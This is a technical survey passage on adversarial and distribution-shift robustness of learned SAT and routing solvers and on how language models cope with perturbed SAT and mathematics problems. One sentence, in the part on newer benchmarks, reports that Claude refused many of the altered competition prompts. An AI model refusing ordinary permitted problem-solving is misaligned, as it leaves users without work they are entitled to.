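### Reading a curve of accuracy against budget

A budget curve shows adversarial accuracy at each value of Δ. It starts at ordinary accuracy, where Δ = 0. The true curve cannot rise, because a larger budget still permits every smaller change. If a measured curve rises, the search at the larger budget missed at least one perturbation that causes an error.

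For NeuroSAT on satisfiable formulas, the curve starts at 79% and is already below 50% at Δ = 0.2%. To turn a percentage into a number of changes, multiply it by the number of literals in the formula, counting repeats. Selsam and colleagues put this at about a thousand for a formula with 40 variables, which gives

0.002 × 1,000 = 2 changes.

A budget of 0.2% is enough to flip the sign of one literal in a 40-variable formula. A 10-variable formula has roughly a quarter as many literals, so the same budget allows only about half a change, and whether the search can make any change depends on how it rounds. A curve averaged over formulas of 10 to 40 variables therefore combines results for different numbers of changes, which matters most at the smallest budgets.

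The drop from 79% to below 50% means that more than a third of NeuroSAT's correct answers depended on a couple of literals. Not every shift of two literals would push accuracy below 50%, since even random changes to 5% of the literals left it at 74%. The search approximates the worst shift of a given size, while random changes show the effect of a shift unrelated to the solver's weaknesses. A real shift within the budget could lower accuracy as much as the search did, barely change it, or even raise it by making the formulas easier.

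The generator may also explain some of the early drop. The two formulas in each of NeuroSAT's training pairs differ by one sign flip, so the network had to learn to change its output in response to a single flip. Formulas with many satisfying assignments might tolerate more changes. A separate curve for them would show whether a steep drop is typical of NeuroSAT or only of nearly unsatisfiable formulas.

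### Searches overstate robustness

The pairing bound requires the true worst-case perturbation, which a search can miss. Accuracy in use could therefore fall below the measured adversarial accuracy, even when the shift is within the budget.

Very small budgets allow exhaustive checking. For a 40-variable formula, 16,000 runs of the network cover every possible change to one literal. Covering every pair of changes takes about 128 million runs, which is feasible for only a few formulas. At a budget of 50 changes, a guarantee would require a proof about the network itself.

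### Shifts that no budget reaches

The rules that add or delete literals keep the number of clauses fixed and use only existing variables, so they cannot turn a 40-variable formula into a 100-variable one at any budget. The rule for maps only adds cities and leaves the old ones in place, so it cannot turn a map of 50 scattered cities into a map of 50 clustered cities. Good results at Δ = 5 therefore do not guarantee good results for a courier whose maps have the same number of cities as the training maps but a different layout.

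Even shifts that the rules can produce may require huge budgets. Turning a satisfiable 40-variable formula into an unrelated one, such as an encoding of a graph problem, can mean removing most of its thousand literals and adding about as many new ones. That is a budget of nearly 200%, while the tests used 5%. Formulas from the same generator also differ this much from one another, but this is not a shift, because the bound compares distributions, not individual formulas.

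Li, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem*, found a similar limit in the hardness-adaptive curriculum (HAC). HAC starts with maps of uniformly scattered cities, uses a gradient step to move the cities so that each map is harder for the solver, and then trains the solver on these maps. The median change in a coordinate was only about 0.023 on a unit square. The solver's worst failures on realistic layouts came on maps with large empty areas, which steps this small cannot create.

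Li and colleagues built TSPLib50 to study layout separately from size. It contains 10,000 maps of 50 cities each, drawn at random from TSPLIB maps. On the original TSPLIB maps, the correlation between the HAC solver's gap and the number of cities was 0.907. A poor average on TSPLIB can therefore reflect the maps' size more than their realistic layouts, and a budget curve for 50-city maps should not be expected to predict it.

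### A robust classifier can rely on a spurious feature

Suppose a generator gives every satisfiable formula fewer than 160 clauses and every unsatisfiable formula more. A classifier that only counts clauses would be right on every formula from this generator. Altering or deleting literals does not change the count, and adding clauses to an unsatisfiable formula only moves it further from the threshold. The classifier would therefore have 100% adversarial accuracy under all three tests for satisfiability, at any budget, but it would still fail on satisfiable formulas with 200 clauses. High adversarial accuracy rules out only spurious features that the permitted changes can alter.

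Low adversarial accuracy has more than one explanation. Geisler and colleagues think NeuroSAT's training data was probably too easy or contained spurious features, but they also consider that the network may not be expressive enough to represent a better solver. The budget curve could look the same in either case.

Two further experiments would help to separate the explanations. The first would test the network's capacity by giving it more rounds or layers while keeping the training data the same. More rounds are worth trying because NeuroSAT took longer on the altered formulas that it classified correctly. The second would test for a spurious feature by checking whether the damaging changes tend to alter the same statistic, such as the balance of signs. If they do, random changes that alter this statistic by the same amount should also do unusual damage.

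### Worst cases and averages can favour different solvers

Li and colleagues compared HAC with their own method, COGS, which trains on maps from a generative model of clustered and scattered layouts. The table gives average optimality gaps on TSPLib50.

| Method | All 10,000 maps | Worst 0.5% of maps |
|---|---|---|
| HAC | 1.818% | 13.4% |
| COGS | 1.828% | 9.9% |

The overall averages are almost equal, with HAC slightly ahead, but COGS is clearly better on the worst 50 maps. On the other 99.5% of maps, the figures imply gaps of 1.76% for HAC and 1.79% for COGS. A company that pays for total mileage would have no reason to switch to COGS, but one that pays a penalty for very long routes might. The same problem applies to budget curves, even though these 50 maps are the worst in a fixed test set and not the worst that a search could find. A solver with higher adversarial accuracy has a better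 guarantee against the worst shift, but another solver may do better on the shift that occurs.

### Wider coverage from solved instances

Altering stored solved formulas is a form of efficient generation, even when a gradient search chooses the changes, so the NP ∩ coNP theorem of Yehuda and colleagues still limits what such tests can cover. Making up to 50 changes to each of 50,000 solved 40-variable formulas can produce up to about 10¹⁵¹ formulas, but there are more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰ ways to place 1,000 literals in 200 clauses. A tiny share can still be representative, so which formulas are missing matters more than how many. Altered unsatisfiable formulas keep the contradictions of the originals, so high adversarial accuracy on them is weak evidence that a solver would recognise other kinds of contradiction.

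### Whether robustness predicts results on outside benchmarks

There is little direct evidence on whether learned solvers that are more robust to perturbation generally do better on other distributions. When Geisler and colleagues fine-tuned NeuroSAT on perturbed formulas, its adversarial accuracy and most of its benchmark scores rose, but its score on the outside benchmark SATLIB fell. They compared only three ways of training one architecture, which is too few to establish a general relationship.

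Another approach shifts the generator itself by a measured amount. Liu and colleagues took two multi-objective routing solvers trained on uniformly scattered maps of 50 cities and tested them on clustered maps, raising the cluster-spread parameter from 1 to 50. The gap to a classical method widened as the parameter grew. Unlike a perturbation budget, this parameter describes a specific change in the layout, but the results apply only to that kind of change.

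Studies of image classifiers have compared many more models, and they provide little evidence that adversarial robustness predicts robustness to natural shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) examines effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images beyond what ordinary accuracy would predict. Across eight comparisons, effective robustness to natural shifts had correlations of −0.26 to 0.61 with effective robustness to artificial changes, such as corruptions and adversarial attacks. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under several natural shifts, though not all. Ordinary accuracy does not predict adversarial robustness in the same way, because classifiers trained in the usual way have almost none, however accurate they are.

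Adversarial training can make a classifier more dependent on spurious features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compares classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image set, with their accuracy on two shifted sets. Adversarially trained models kept about the same share of their ImageNet accuracy as other models on ImageNet-C, which corrupts the original images, but a smaller share on ObjectNet, which changes backgrounds and viewpoints. The likely explanation is that they relied more on backgrounds, which often predict the object in a photograph.

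The distance between two sources may also be a poor predictor of how much robustness carries over. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust image classifiers on several domains and tested them on a new one. The classifiers kept some robustness, but the amount did not correlate well with the measured visual similarity between the domains. Images differ from formulas in many ways, so these results may not hold for solvers, but they are a reason not to assume that a budget curve predicts benchmark scores.

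Theory suggests that training on adversarially perturbed data can make a classifier either more or less robust to distribution shift. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analyse a linear classifier on data with one feature that always determines the label, apart from noise, and a spurious one that is only correlated with it. They train a classifier, perturb the training data to mislead it, train a second classifier on the result and test it on data without the correlation. When the spurious feature is easier to read and strongly correlated with the label, the perturbations make the second classifier less robust to the shift. When the correlation is moderate, small perturbations with a limit on the change to each coordinate can make it more robust. Experiments on artificial data with two features matched the analysis.

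## Training on harder and broader instances

Once a search has found formulas or maps that a network gets wrong, researchers can train the network on them. They have also tried using rewards instead of labels, emphasising hard instances, mixing several distributions, and leaving the exact work to a classical solver. Some of these methods avoid the limit on fast generators of labelled instances, while others only make better use of existing labels.

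### Fine-tuning NeuroSAT on altered formulas

Geisler and colleagues first trained NeuroSAT as usual for 60 epochs, or passes through the training set. They then fine-tuned it for ten more epochs, running their gradient search on 5% of the training formulas and adding the altered formulas to the training. The perturbation rules determined the correct labels. The fine-tuning targets thin coverage of the space around each training formula and spurious features that changes to literals can alter.

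For satisfiable formulas, training used a perturbation budget of 1% of the literals, about ten changes in a 40-variable formula, because stronger perturbations harmed the network. At the 5% budget used in testing, the search makes NeuroSAT misclassify more than 80% of satisfiable formulas. Training on examples that the network nearly always gets wrong may push it towards answering "satisfiable" whatever the formula.

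For comparison, they trained another network on 10% more ordinary formulas. The table gives average accuracy in percent over at least five training runs.

| Test formulas | Ordinary training | 10% more data | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables | 89.1 ± 0.10 | 89.1 ± 0.07 | 89.6 ± 0.06 |
| 10–40 variables, after the search | 50.0 ± 1.16 | 49.6 ± 1.52 | 54.0 ± 0.48 |
| 50–100 variables | 81.1 ± 0.64 | 81.2 ± 0.89 | 82.7 ± 0.50 |
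| 50–100 variables, after the search | 39.4 ± 3.15 | 37.9 ± 2.62 | 44.4 ± 1.19 |
| 100–300 variables | 64.4 ± 1.53 | 65.3 ± 1.63 | 67.0 ± 0.74 |
| UNI3SAT (random 3-SAT) | 86.0 ± 0.75 | 85.1 ± 0.80 | 86.9 ± 0.39 |
| SATLIB | 66.1 ± 3.07 | 66.2 ± 4.71 | 63.7 ± 1.88 |

If the ± figures are standard errors, the gain after the search is about three standard errors on 10–40 variables, two on 50–100 and one and a half on 100–300. If they are standard deviations across five runs, the standard errors are less than half as large and all three gains are clear. In either case, the fall on SATLIB could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement there.

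The ten extra epochs also gave the fine-tuned network 17% more training, whereas the comparison network had only 10% more data. Ten extra epochs on ordinary formulas would have been a better control. The extra training alone might explain part of the gain on larger formulas, but it is less likely to explain the gain after the search, because extra data did not improve that score.

Even with that gain, the fine-tuned network scored only 54%. A program that always answers "unsatisfiable" would score 50% after any search, because half the test formulas are unsatisfiable and the perturbations never change a label. Geisler and colleagues take the network's remaining weakness as a sign that NeuroSAT is not expressive enough.

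Fine-tuning is still limited to labelled generators, because it only alters formulas that a solver has already labelled. It saves solver time but spends a lot of time running the network. If the search takes its full 500 gradient steps on one formula in 20, it adds an average of 25 passes through the network per training formula. Ten epochs of fine-tuning could then take about four times as much compute as the original 60 epochs of training.

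### When a routing solver adapts only to the perturbation

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on POMO, the routing solver that learns from the lengths of its own tours. They took maps of 100 uniformly scattered cities, moved the cities in the direction that raised POMO's loss, and rescaled each map to fit the unit square. The moves could be large, and the new optimal tour was unknown, but POMO trains without optimal tours, so they needed the exact solver Concorde only for the test maps.

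The table compares average optimality gaps for several ways of training. The perturbed maps were designed to be hard for the original POMO. The rotated maps are uniform maps with some cities rotated about a corner of the square. Where there are three models, each one solves every map and only the best tour is counted.

| Training | Ordinary maps | Perturbed maps | Rotated maps | 200 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
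| Ordinary, one model | 0.144% | 35.803% | 0.471% | 1.658% |
| Adversarial, one model | 0.365% | 0.390% | 0.640% | 2.667% |
| Adversarial, three models | 0.255% | 0.295% | 0.508% | 2.362% |
| Hardness-weighted, three models | 0.135% | 0.344% | 0.204% | 1.414% |
| Collaborative framework, three models | 0.118% | 0.236% | 0.193% | 1.383% |

The classical solver LKH-3 had a gap of 0.002% on the perturbed maps, so they were not hard in general. Plain adversarial training on such maps almost removed POMO's weakness on them, but made it worse on ordinary maps and on all six shifted test sets in the study, which varied the layout, the size or both. Three adversarially trained models together did worse than a single ordinary POMO on all six sets.

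### Several models that share the training instances

The collaborative framework is Zhou and colleagues' attempt to keep the robustness without this loss. It starts with three copies of an ordinary trained POMO and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of ordinary maps.
2. For each map, make one perturbed version aimed at each of the three models, called local attacks.
3. Make a further version, the global attack, by perturbing the map against whichever model currently finds the shortest tour on it.
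4. Pool the ordinary and perturbed maps. A small network, the router, scores how useful each map would be for each model, and each model trains on its highest-scoring maps.
5. Reward the router according to how much the best of the three tours has improved.

The router is needed only for training. In use, all three models solve every map.

The global attack is meant to produce more varied maps, because the model under attack can change from one gradient step to the next. But the attack took only one step in the main experiments, so the global version was the same as the local version for the best model, apart from random variation. In the experiment that tested each component separately, the attack took two steps, and the router mattered more than the global attack.

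Much of the framework's improvement over plain adversarial training probably comes from including ordinary maps in training. The hardness-weighted method has no router, but it also trains on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed maps, and it achieves most of the framework's improvement over plain adversarial training on every test except the perturbed maps. On 39 maps from TSPLIB, the average gap is 8.9% for ordinary POMO, 8.4% for plain adversarial training, 5.8% for the hardness-weighted method and 5.7% for the framework. More than half of the framework's advantage over ordinary POMO comes from a single map, on which ordinary POMO had a gap of 83%. Without that map, plain adversarial training does worse than ordinary POMO, with an average gap of 8.3% compared with 7.0%, and the framework averages 5.6%.

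The framework has a clearer lead in vehicle routing. Over 23 instances from the benchmark library CVRPLIB, the average gaps are 11.4% for ordinary POMO, 9.6% for the hardness-weighted method and 8.3% for the framework.

Taking the best of three tours also helps, whatever the models were trained on. Zhou and colleagues did not test three ordinary POMO models together, so the size of this effect is unknown, but two other results suggest it is large. On MatNet, plain adversarial training gave a gap of 0.817% on ordinary instances with one model and 0.299% with three, while the full framework reached 0.246%. A single larger POMO, with 18 encoder layers instead of six, did about as badly after adversarial training as the small single model, with gaps of 0.335% on ordinary maps and 0.406% on perturbed ones. This weakens the argument that plain adversarial training fails because one model has too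 little capacity, although a larger model may also need longer training.

Training the framework took 85 hours, compared with 32 for three adversarially trained models. Extending the adversarial training to about 85 hours hardly helped, leaving gaps of 0.246% on ordinary maps and 0.278% on perturbed ones. Running three trained models also takes three times as much computation as running one.

### Hard instances for several objectives

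Some routing problems have competing objectives, such as distance and travel time. Solvers for them usually take a preference, such as (0.7, 0.3), which sets how much each objective counts, and return a different tour for each preference. Liu and colleagues suspected that these solvers do well on some preferences and badly on others. Their training method for two objectives works as follows:

1. Choose 101 evenly spaced preferences. For each one, take 100 ordinary instances and alter them with three gradient steps that make the solver worse at that preference. The 10,100 resulting hard instances stay fixed.
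2. In each of 200 epochs, draw 10,000 new ordinary instances and fill every training batch evenly from the new and the hard instances.
3. For each batch, pick a preference, try several slightly different ones, and train on the one with the highest value of

max over k of λₖ |fₖ − zₖ*|,

where λₖ is the weight on objective k, fₖ is the cost of the solver's tour and zₖ* is the ideal cost for that objective alone. If the weights are (0.7, 0.3) and the tour exceeds the ideal costs by 1 and 4, the value is 1.2, from the second objective. A high value does not always mean that the solver did badly. With all the weight on one objective, a perfect tour scores 0, but with balanced weights even the best tour usually scores more, because no tour is ideal for both. The rule may therefore favour balanced preferences over ones where the solver is weak.

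Liu and colleagues tested the solvers on clustered instances, whereas the training set was built from uniform ones. The gaps below compare the solvers' sets of tours on 100-city instances with those of a classical method based on LKH. A negative gap means the learned solver did better.

| Solver | Two objectives, before | Two objectives, after | Three objectives, before | Three objectives, after |
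|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMOCO | 1.40% | 0.06% | 3.07% | 0.96% |
| CNH | 0.85% | −0.09% | 2.13% | 0.80% |
| EMNH | 1.19% | 0.57% | 2.99% | 0.36% |

The gains were smaller on larger maps. On clustered maps of 200 cities, CNH's gap fell from 2.18% to 1.60%. PMOCO and CNH, the two solvers tested on an outside benchmark, improved on all six of its instances. Each instance combines two 100-city TSPLIB maps whose cities are spread fairly evenly over a rectangle, so the benchmark is a mild test of a change in layout.

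These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the hard instances caused the improvement, because the solvers in the "before" columns did not get the 200 extra epochs of training. Longer training might also explain why CNH improved on ordinary 200-city maps, from 2.21% to 1.54%. A better control would have been to train the original solvers for another 200 epochs on ordinary instances alone. The published comparisons also lack error bars and results for the retrained solvers on newly perturbed instances.

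Extra computation at solving time can produce similar gains. *Evolving Neural Solvers for Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for CNH solving each two-objective map in 64 combinations of rotations and reflections and keeping the best tours. On ordinary 200-city maps, this raised its hypervolume, a measure of the quality and variety of a set of tours, from 0.729 to 0.734. Liu and colleagues' training raised hypervolume from 0.732 to 0.737. But solving 200 maps this way took 1.7 hours, compared with about two minutes for the retrained solver.

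### Rewards on unlimited fresh instances

POMO and the multi-objective solvers avoid the limit on labelled generators because they learn from rewards. POMO builds one tour from each starting city, and the average length b of these tours serves as a baseline. If c(τ) is the length of tour τ and p(τ) is the probability that the network builds it, the gradient of the loss is the average of

(c(τ) − b) ∇ log p(τ).

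Training adjusts the network's weights in the direction opposite to this gradient. If three tours have lengths 10, 11 and 12, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely, while the second has no effect. The procedure never uses the optimal tour, so every training map can be new.

Training on fresh maps addresses sparse sampling but doesn't broaden a narrow distribution. Zhou and colleagues trained POMO on 300 million maps, each with 200 uniformly scattered cities. Its gap was 0.736% on new maps of the same kind and 63.5% on perturbed ones, where LKH-3's gap was 0.005%. The comparison of MatNet trained on fixed and fresh data also supports this, as it found little difference in robustness.

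Training without labels also helps in SAT. In *G4SATBench* (2023), every graph neural network tested found more satisfying assignments after such training than after training on known assignments. But failing to find an assignment does not prove that none exists, so it does not help with unsatisfiable formulas, which are harder to label.

### Giving hard instances more weight

The hardness-weighted method in the routing comparison is an adaptation of HAC, the curriculum that moves cities to make maps harder. A curriculum changes the difficulty of the training data as training goes on. HAC does this partly through weights. If hᵢ is the hardness of map i, estimated from the solver's own tours, the map's weight in the training loss is

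wᵢ = exp(tanh(hᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(tanh(hⱼ)/T).

Tanh keeps the hardness between −1 and 1, and the temperature T starts at 20 and falls during training. At T = 20, the hardest map can count at most 1.1 times as much as the easiest, but at T = 1 it could count 7.4 times as much. Training therefore weights all maps almost equally at first and later gives more weight to those the network fails on.

This approach reduces the training wasted on maps the solver already handles, and it needs no labels. However, it requires extra gradient computations and can emphasise only maps that the generator and the small moves produce, which is why HAC still performed poorly on maps with large empty areas.

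For SAT, *G4SATBench* found that training on larger and harder formulas helped networks generalise across levels of difficulty. If the training needs labels, harder formulas also take much more solver time to label. Curricula can also shorten training. Mojžíšek and colleagues used one to train a NeuroSAT-style network to 85% accuracy in about 30 minutes, while the original implementation needed more than five hours. That result does not show whether the curriculum improves performance on unfamiliar formulas.

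### Mixing distributions

If the training distribution is too narrow, one can train on several distributions D₁, …, D_K at once and minimise a weighted sum of the average costs,

Σₖ wₖ · (average cost on Dₖ), with weights that add up to 1.

Training and test distributions can differ in layout, size or constraints. In vehicle routing, suppose customers order five units on average. A vehicle that holds 20 units serves about four customers per route, while one that holds 250 serves about 50, so an instance with 100 customers becomes almost a travelling salesperson problem. *Rethinking Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) reports that solvers trained at one level of constraint tightness do much worse at others. It proposes drawing the tightness of each training instance at random from a wide range and giving the network several expert modules. The resulting solver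 did well from very tight to very loose constraints, but this is little evidence of how it would handle changes in layout, which the training did not vary.

Both the choice of training distributions and their number matter. In *G4SATBench*, NeuroSAT transferred well after training on random formulas or on artificial formulas that imitate industrial ones, but poorly after training on encodings of three graph problems, including clique. Training on a mixture can still teach a network a narrow rule. For example, BERT trained on data from both SimpleLogic generators failed on data from a slightly altered version of one of them.

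The limit for labelled data still applies when mixing generators, because a program that picks one of several fast generators at random is itself a fast generator. Routing solvers that learn from rewards avoid this limit, but someone still has to guess which distributions will matter.

In *MixRoute*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have turned to mixtures too quickly. They trained a POMO-style solver only on uniform instances with 100 customers and changed how it normalises its embeddings (rescales them to a standard range). Batch normalisation uses statistics from many maps together, instance normalisation those of one map, and layer normalisation those of one city's embedding. MixRoute computes all three and learns how to weight them for each city. Yi and colleagues tested it on 179 shifted datasets that vary the layout, customer demand, vehicle capacity or delivery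 times, and report better generalisation than earlier learned solvers.

If so, some of the losses that researchers blame on narrow training come from the model itself. But Yi and colleagues compared MixRoute with other solvers' published models, which had different training budgets, and the instances in all 179 datasets are the same size as the training instances. Training MixRoute itself on a mixture would show whether broader data still helps.

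### Leaving the exact work to a classical solver

The remaining option is to let a network guide a solver that guarantees the answer. *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (Tönshoff and Grohe, 2025) does this for SAT. A graph neural network processes the formula once and gives each variable x a positive weight w(x) and a value to try first. Whenever the solver chooses a variable, it takes the one with the highest w(x) · score(x), where score(x) comes from the solver's usual rule.

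Tönshoff and Grohe train the network by reinforcement learning. For each training formula, they sample several sets of weights and values, run the solver with each and count its decisions. Settings that need fewer decisions than the average for that formula become more likely. If three runs take 100, 200 and 300 decisions, the settings used in the first become more likely and those used in the third less likely. Comparing runs on the same formula keeps hard formulas from dominating training just because they need more decisions.

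This method needs no labels and, unlike training to find assignments, also works on unsatisfiable formulas, because the solver proves the answer. The trained networks cut average solving times, by more than half in some cases, and also helped on formulas larger and harder than those in training. However, every training step requires several complete solver runs. Formulas that take hours to solve are therefore impractical for training, so researchers still have an incentive to choose small or easy ones.

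A hybrid solver can also perform well when its network is weak. When DIMES, a learned TSP solver that produces a heat-map, built tours greedily, its gap was 14.65% on ordinary maps and 19.29% on the maps perturbed against POMO. With a strong tree search, the gaps fell to 0.05% and 0.19%. Zhou and colleagues point to other work in which the same kind of search found good tours from a heat-map that was almost entirely zeros. The hybrid's robustness may therefore depend little on what the network learned.

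## Language models as solvers

People now give satisfiability, routing and mathematics problems to general language models such as GPT-5 and Claude, which are trained on vast amounts of text. Developers rarely publish that text, so outside researchers can't compare it with a test set. Distribution shift may explain a low score on a family of formulas, while a high score may mean that the training text included the test problems.

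Developers also train these models by rewarding answers that a program can check. *NP-Engine* (2025) provides generators and verifiers for ten NP-hard tasks, including TSP. Like POMO's training, this kind of training avoids the limit on fast generators of labelled instances, although rewarding the answer "unsatisfiable" still requires a label.

Unlike NeuroSAT, a language model can also write and run code. *SAT-RL* (2026) describes training models to write programs that call exact solvers.

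### Memory, spurious features and long computations

Suppose a cook peels 5 onions a minute and then fries them in batches of 20, at 6 minutes per batch. How long do 100 onions take? Peeling takes 20 minutes and frying takes 30, so the answer is 50 minutes. If a model gets this right, changing the problem can reveal how reliable its method is:

- If the model memorised the published answer, it will fail when the numbers change.
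- If it relies on a spurious feature, such as the usual wording, it may cope with new numbers but fail when the wording changes and the calculation stays the same.
- If it makes mistakes in long computations, it will fail more often as the number of steps grows, and running code should remove most of the errors.

### 3-SAT across the phase transition

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested models on random 3-SAT formulas with at most ten variables and between 1 and 11 clauses per variable. They presented each formula as a menu and each clause as a guest, who was satisfied if the order included a dish they liked or left out one they disliked. The models had to find an order that satisfied everyone or report that none existed.

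GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well far from the threshold of about 4.27 clauses per variable, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near it. DeepSeek R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before answering, did better near the threshold than the others did on easy formulas.

Hazra and colleagues argue that the other models rely on statistical patterns, which are weak near the threshold. Those models may also benefit from lucky guesses, since they did better on formulas that a larger share of assignments satisfies. R1's accuracy hardly depended on this share. Its errors looked like failures of long computation. For example, it checked 47 of 48 clauses, lost track of a variable after backtracking, or stopped before finishing the search. Ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments, so a simple program could have tried them all.

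*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models on larger formulas, with 75 variables and 3.5 to 5.5 clauses per variable. Most models scored close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5, where nearly all formulas are satisfiable, and close to 0% from 5.0 upwards, where nearly all are unsatisfiable, because they answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula. Only GPT-5 gave this answer steadily less often as the ratio rose. Even that is weak evidence of solving, because a model could produce the same trend by counting clauses.

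A second experiment removed this clue. It paired unsatisfiable formulas, with 3.5 to 4.0 clauses per variable, with versions made satisfiable by a single edit, usually a change to one literal. A model scored only if it classified both formulas in a pair correctly. Always giving the same answer scores 0% on this test, and random guessing scores 25%. GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables. With 50 variables it scored 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished, so that figure is uncertain. Most models without long reasoning scored below 20% with 25 or more variables, even though their ordinary accuracy was about 50%.

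GPT-5 did well on similar pairs of 2-SAT formulas with up to 50 variables. 2-SAT formulas have two literals per clause and can be solved in polynomial time, so its drop in performance on 3-SAT probably comes from the longer search, not from the number of variables alone.

Zhang, Chen and Chen also translated the formulas into vertex-cover problems and found that most models gave the same answer to both versions more than 80% of the time. They interpret this as a sign of stable decision rules, but a model that always answers "yes" would also give the same answer to both versions.

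### Same formula, different variable names

Near the threshold, the number of clauses per variable and the difficulty of a random formula change together. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) separates them with unsatisfiable formulas built from graphs. Each edge is a variable, and each node requires an odd or even number of its edges to be true. The contradiction has a short proof on ladder-shaped graphs, but every resolution proof is exponentially long on expanders, which are densely interconnected. The two kinds have almost the same clause ratio, but with about 60 variables the classical solver Glucose typically ran into 5,550 contradictions on expanders, compared with 117 on ladders.

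| Formulas | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, unsatisfiable | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder, unsatisfiable | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random, satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Llama 4 did better on the formulas that were harder for Glucose, while the other two models did worse on them. The random unsatisfiable formulas were the easiest for Glucose, but Llama 4 and Mistral almost never classified them correctly. A formula's difficulty for a classical solver is therefore a poor predictor of these models' errors.

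Verma's clearest test for spurious features used pigeonhole formulas. These textbook formulas encode the impossible task of putting n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no sharing. Llama 3.3 correctly classified all five standard formulas, but only 6.7% of the 75 versions with renamed variables and shuffled clauses. These changes affect neither the answer nor the length of the shortest proof, so longer computation can't explain the drop. The model must have relied on the formula's appearance or on memorised text. It also called 18.8% of satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole formulas unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and clause ratio. Llama 4 did badly on both the original and the renamed pigeonhole formulas. All three models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these results are not evidence of how those models behave.

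### Mathematics problems with new numbers or a new method

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) introduced templates for school mathematics problems, including the one that the onion problem follows. Each template varies the names and numbers but keeps the calculation the same. The resulting versions are sound perturbations of a word problem because a program can compute the answer to each one.

Researchers usually test a random sample of versions of a problem. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for difficult versions instead. Their method changes one name or number at a time and keeps the versions on which the model's internal activations during its response differ most from those on versions it solved correctly. They tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4, all from 2024. Accuracy fell up to five times as much as on random versions, though some of the drop may come from harder arithmetic,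 which a calculator would fix. Fine-tuning on difficult versions also improved robustness more consistently than fine-tuning on easy ones.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) changes 279 competition problems in two ways. A simple change leaves the original method valid, while a hard change is a small edit that requires a different, more difficult method. The models could not use code, because brute-force programs would have solved many of the problems.

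| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath's scores show the pattern expected from memorisation. On problems from the source dataset's public training set, it scored 32.3% in their original form and 7.3% after a simple change. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2% in their original form and 7.8% after the change. o1-mini's scores do not show this pattern.

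The hard changes test whether a model keeps using a familiar method when it no longer applies. In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the changed problem, the three are chosen in order and the second must also sit between the other two, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods. The changed problems also require more mathematics, so o1-mini's 16-point drop doesn't measure memorisation alone.

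Newer models are less affected by changes in presentation. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 text transformations to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Most leading models were largely unaffected, although Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. They also did worse on later problems when they solved several in one conversation, which suggests that earlier work interfered with later steps.

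*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a measure close to adversarial accuracy. It is the largest drop in accuracy, on problems that a model always solves, across several kinds of rewrite, such as new names, typos or irrelevant details. The paper calls a drop of at least 25 percentage points "spurious". That label is too specific, since irrelevant details could confuse a model that was using the right method. *ReverseMath* (2026) tests more directly for memorised answers by keeping a problem's context and changing which quantity has to be found. In the onion problem, one could give the total time of 50 minutes and ask for the number of onions.

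### NP-hard tasks in new wording

Benchmarks with adjustable problem sizes can stay difficult as models improve. In *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (2025), which covers 25 NP-complete problems, every model scored below 10% at the highest difficulty. A model's score could fall as problems get larger because it uses a poor method or because it makes mistakes carrying out a long but correct one.

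In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) paired 12 NP-complete problems with similar problems that have polynomial-time algorithms. For example, they paired 3-colouring a graph with 2-colouring it. A language model repeatedly rewrote each task to remove textbook wording, stopping when four other models failed or after ten rounds. The tested models then wrote a Python program for each task.

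GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 12 models tested, solved 68.4% of the NP-complete tasks and 94.4% of the polynomial-time ones. For satisfiability, it solved 76.9% of the 3-SAT tasks and 97.4% of the 2-SAT tasks. Giving the programs ten times as long to run raised average accuracy on NP-complete tasks only from 28.5% to 31.9%, so slow programs were not the main problem. Runtime errors caused 44.1% of the failures, and nearly half of those errors came from malformed or incomplete code.

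The rewriting itself lowered accuracy by 29.6 points on polynomial-time tasks and 19.5 points on NP-complete ones. The models evidently relied on familiar wording to some extent, but the new versions may also be harder to understand, and some may be unsound. People checked 480 rewritten tasks and removed 20 in which the rewriting had changed the task or introduced an error. At that rate, about 70 of the unchecked tasks would have the same problems.

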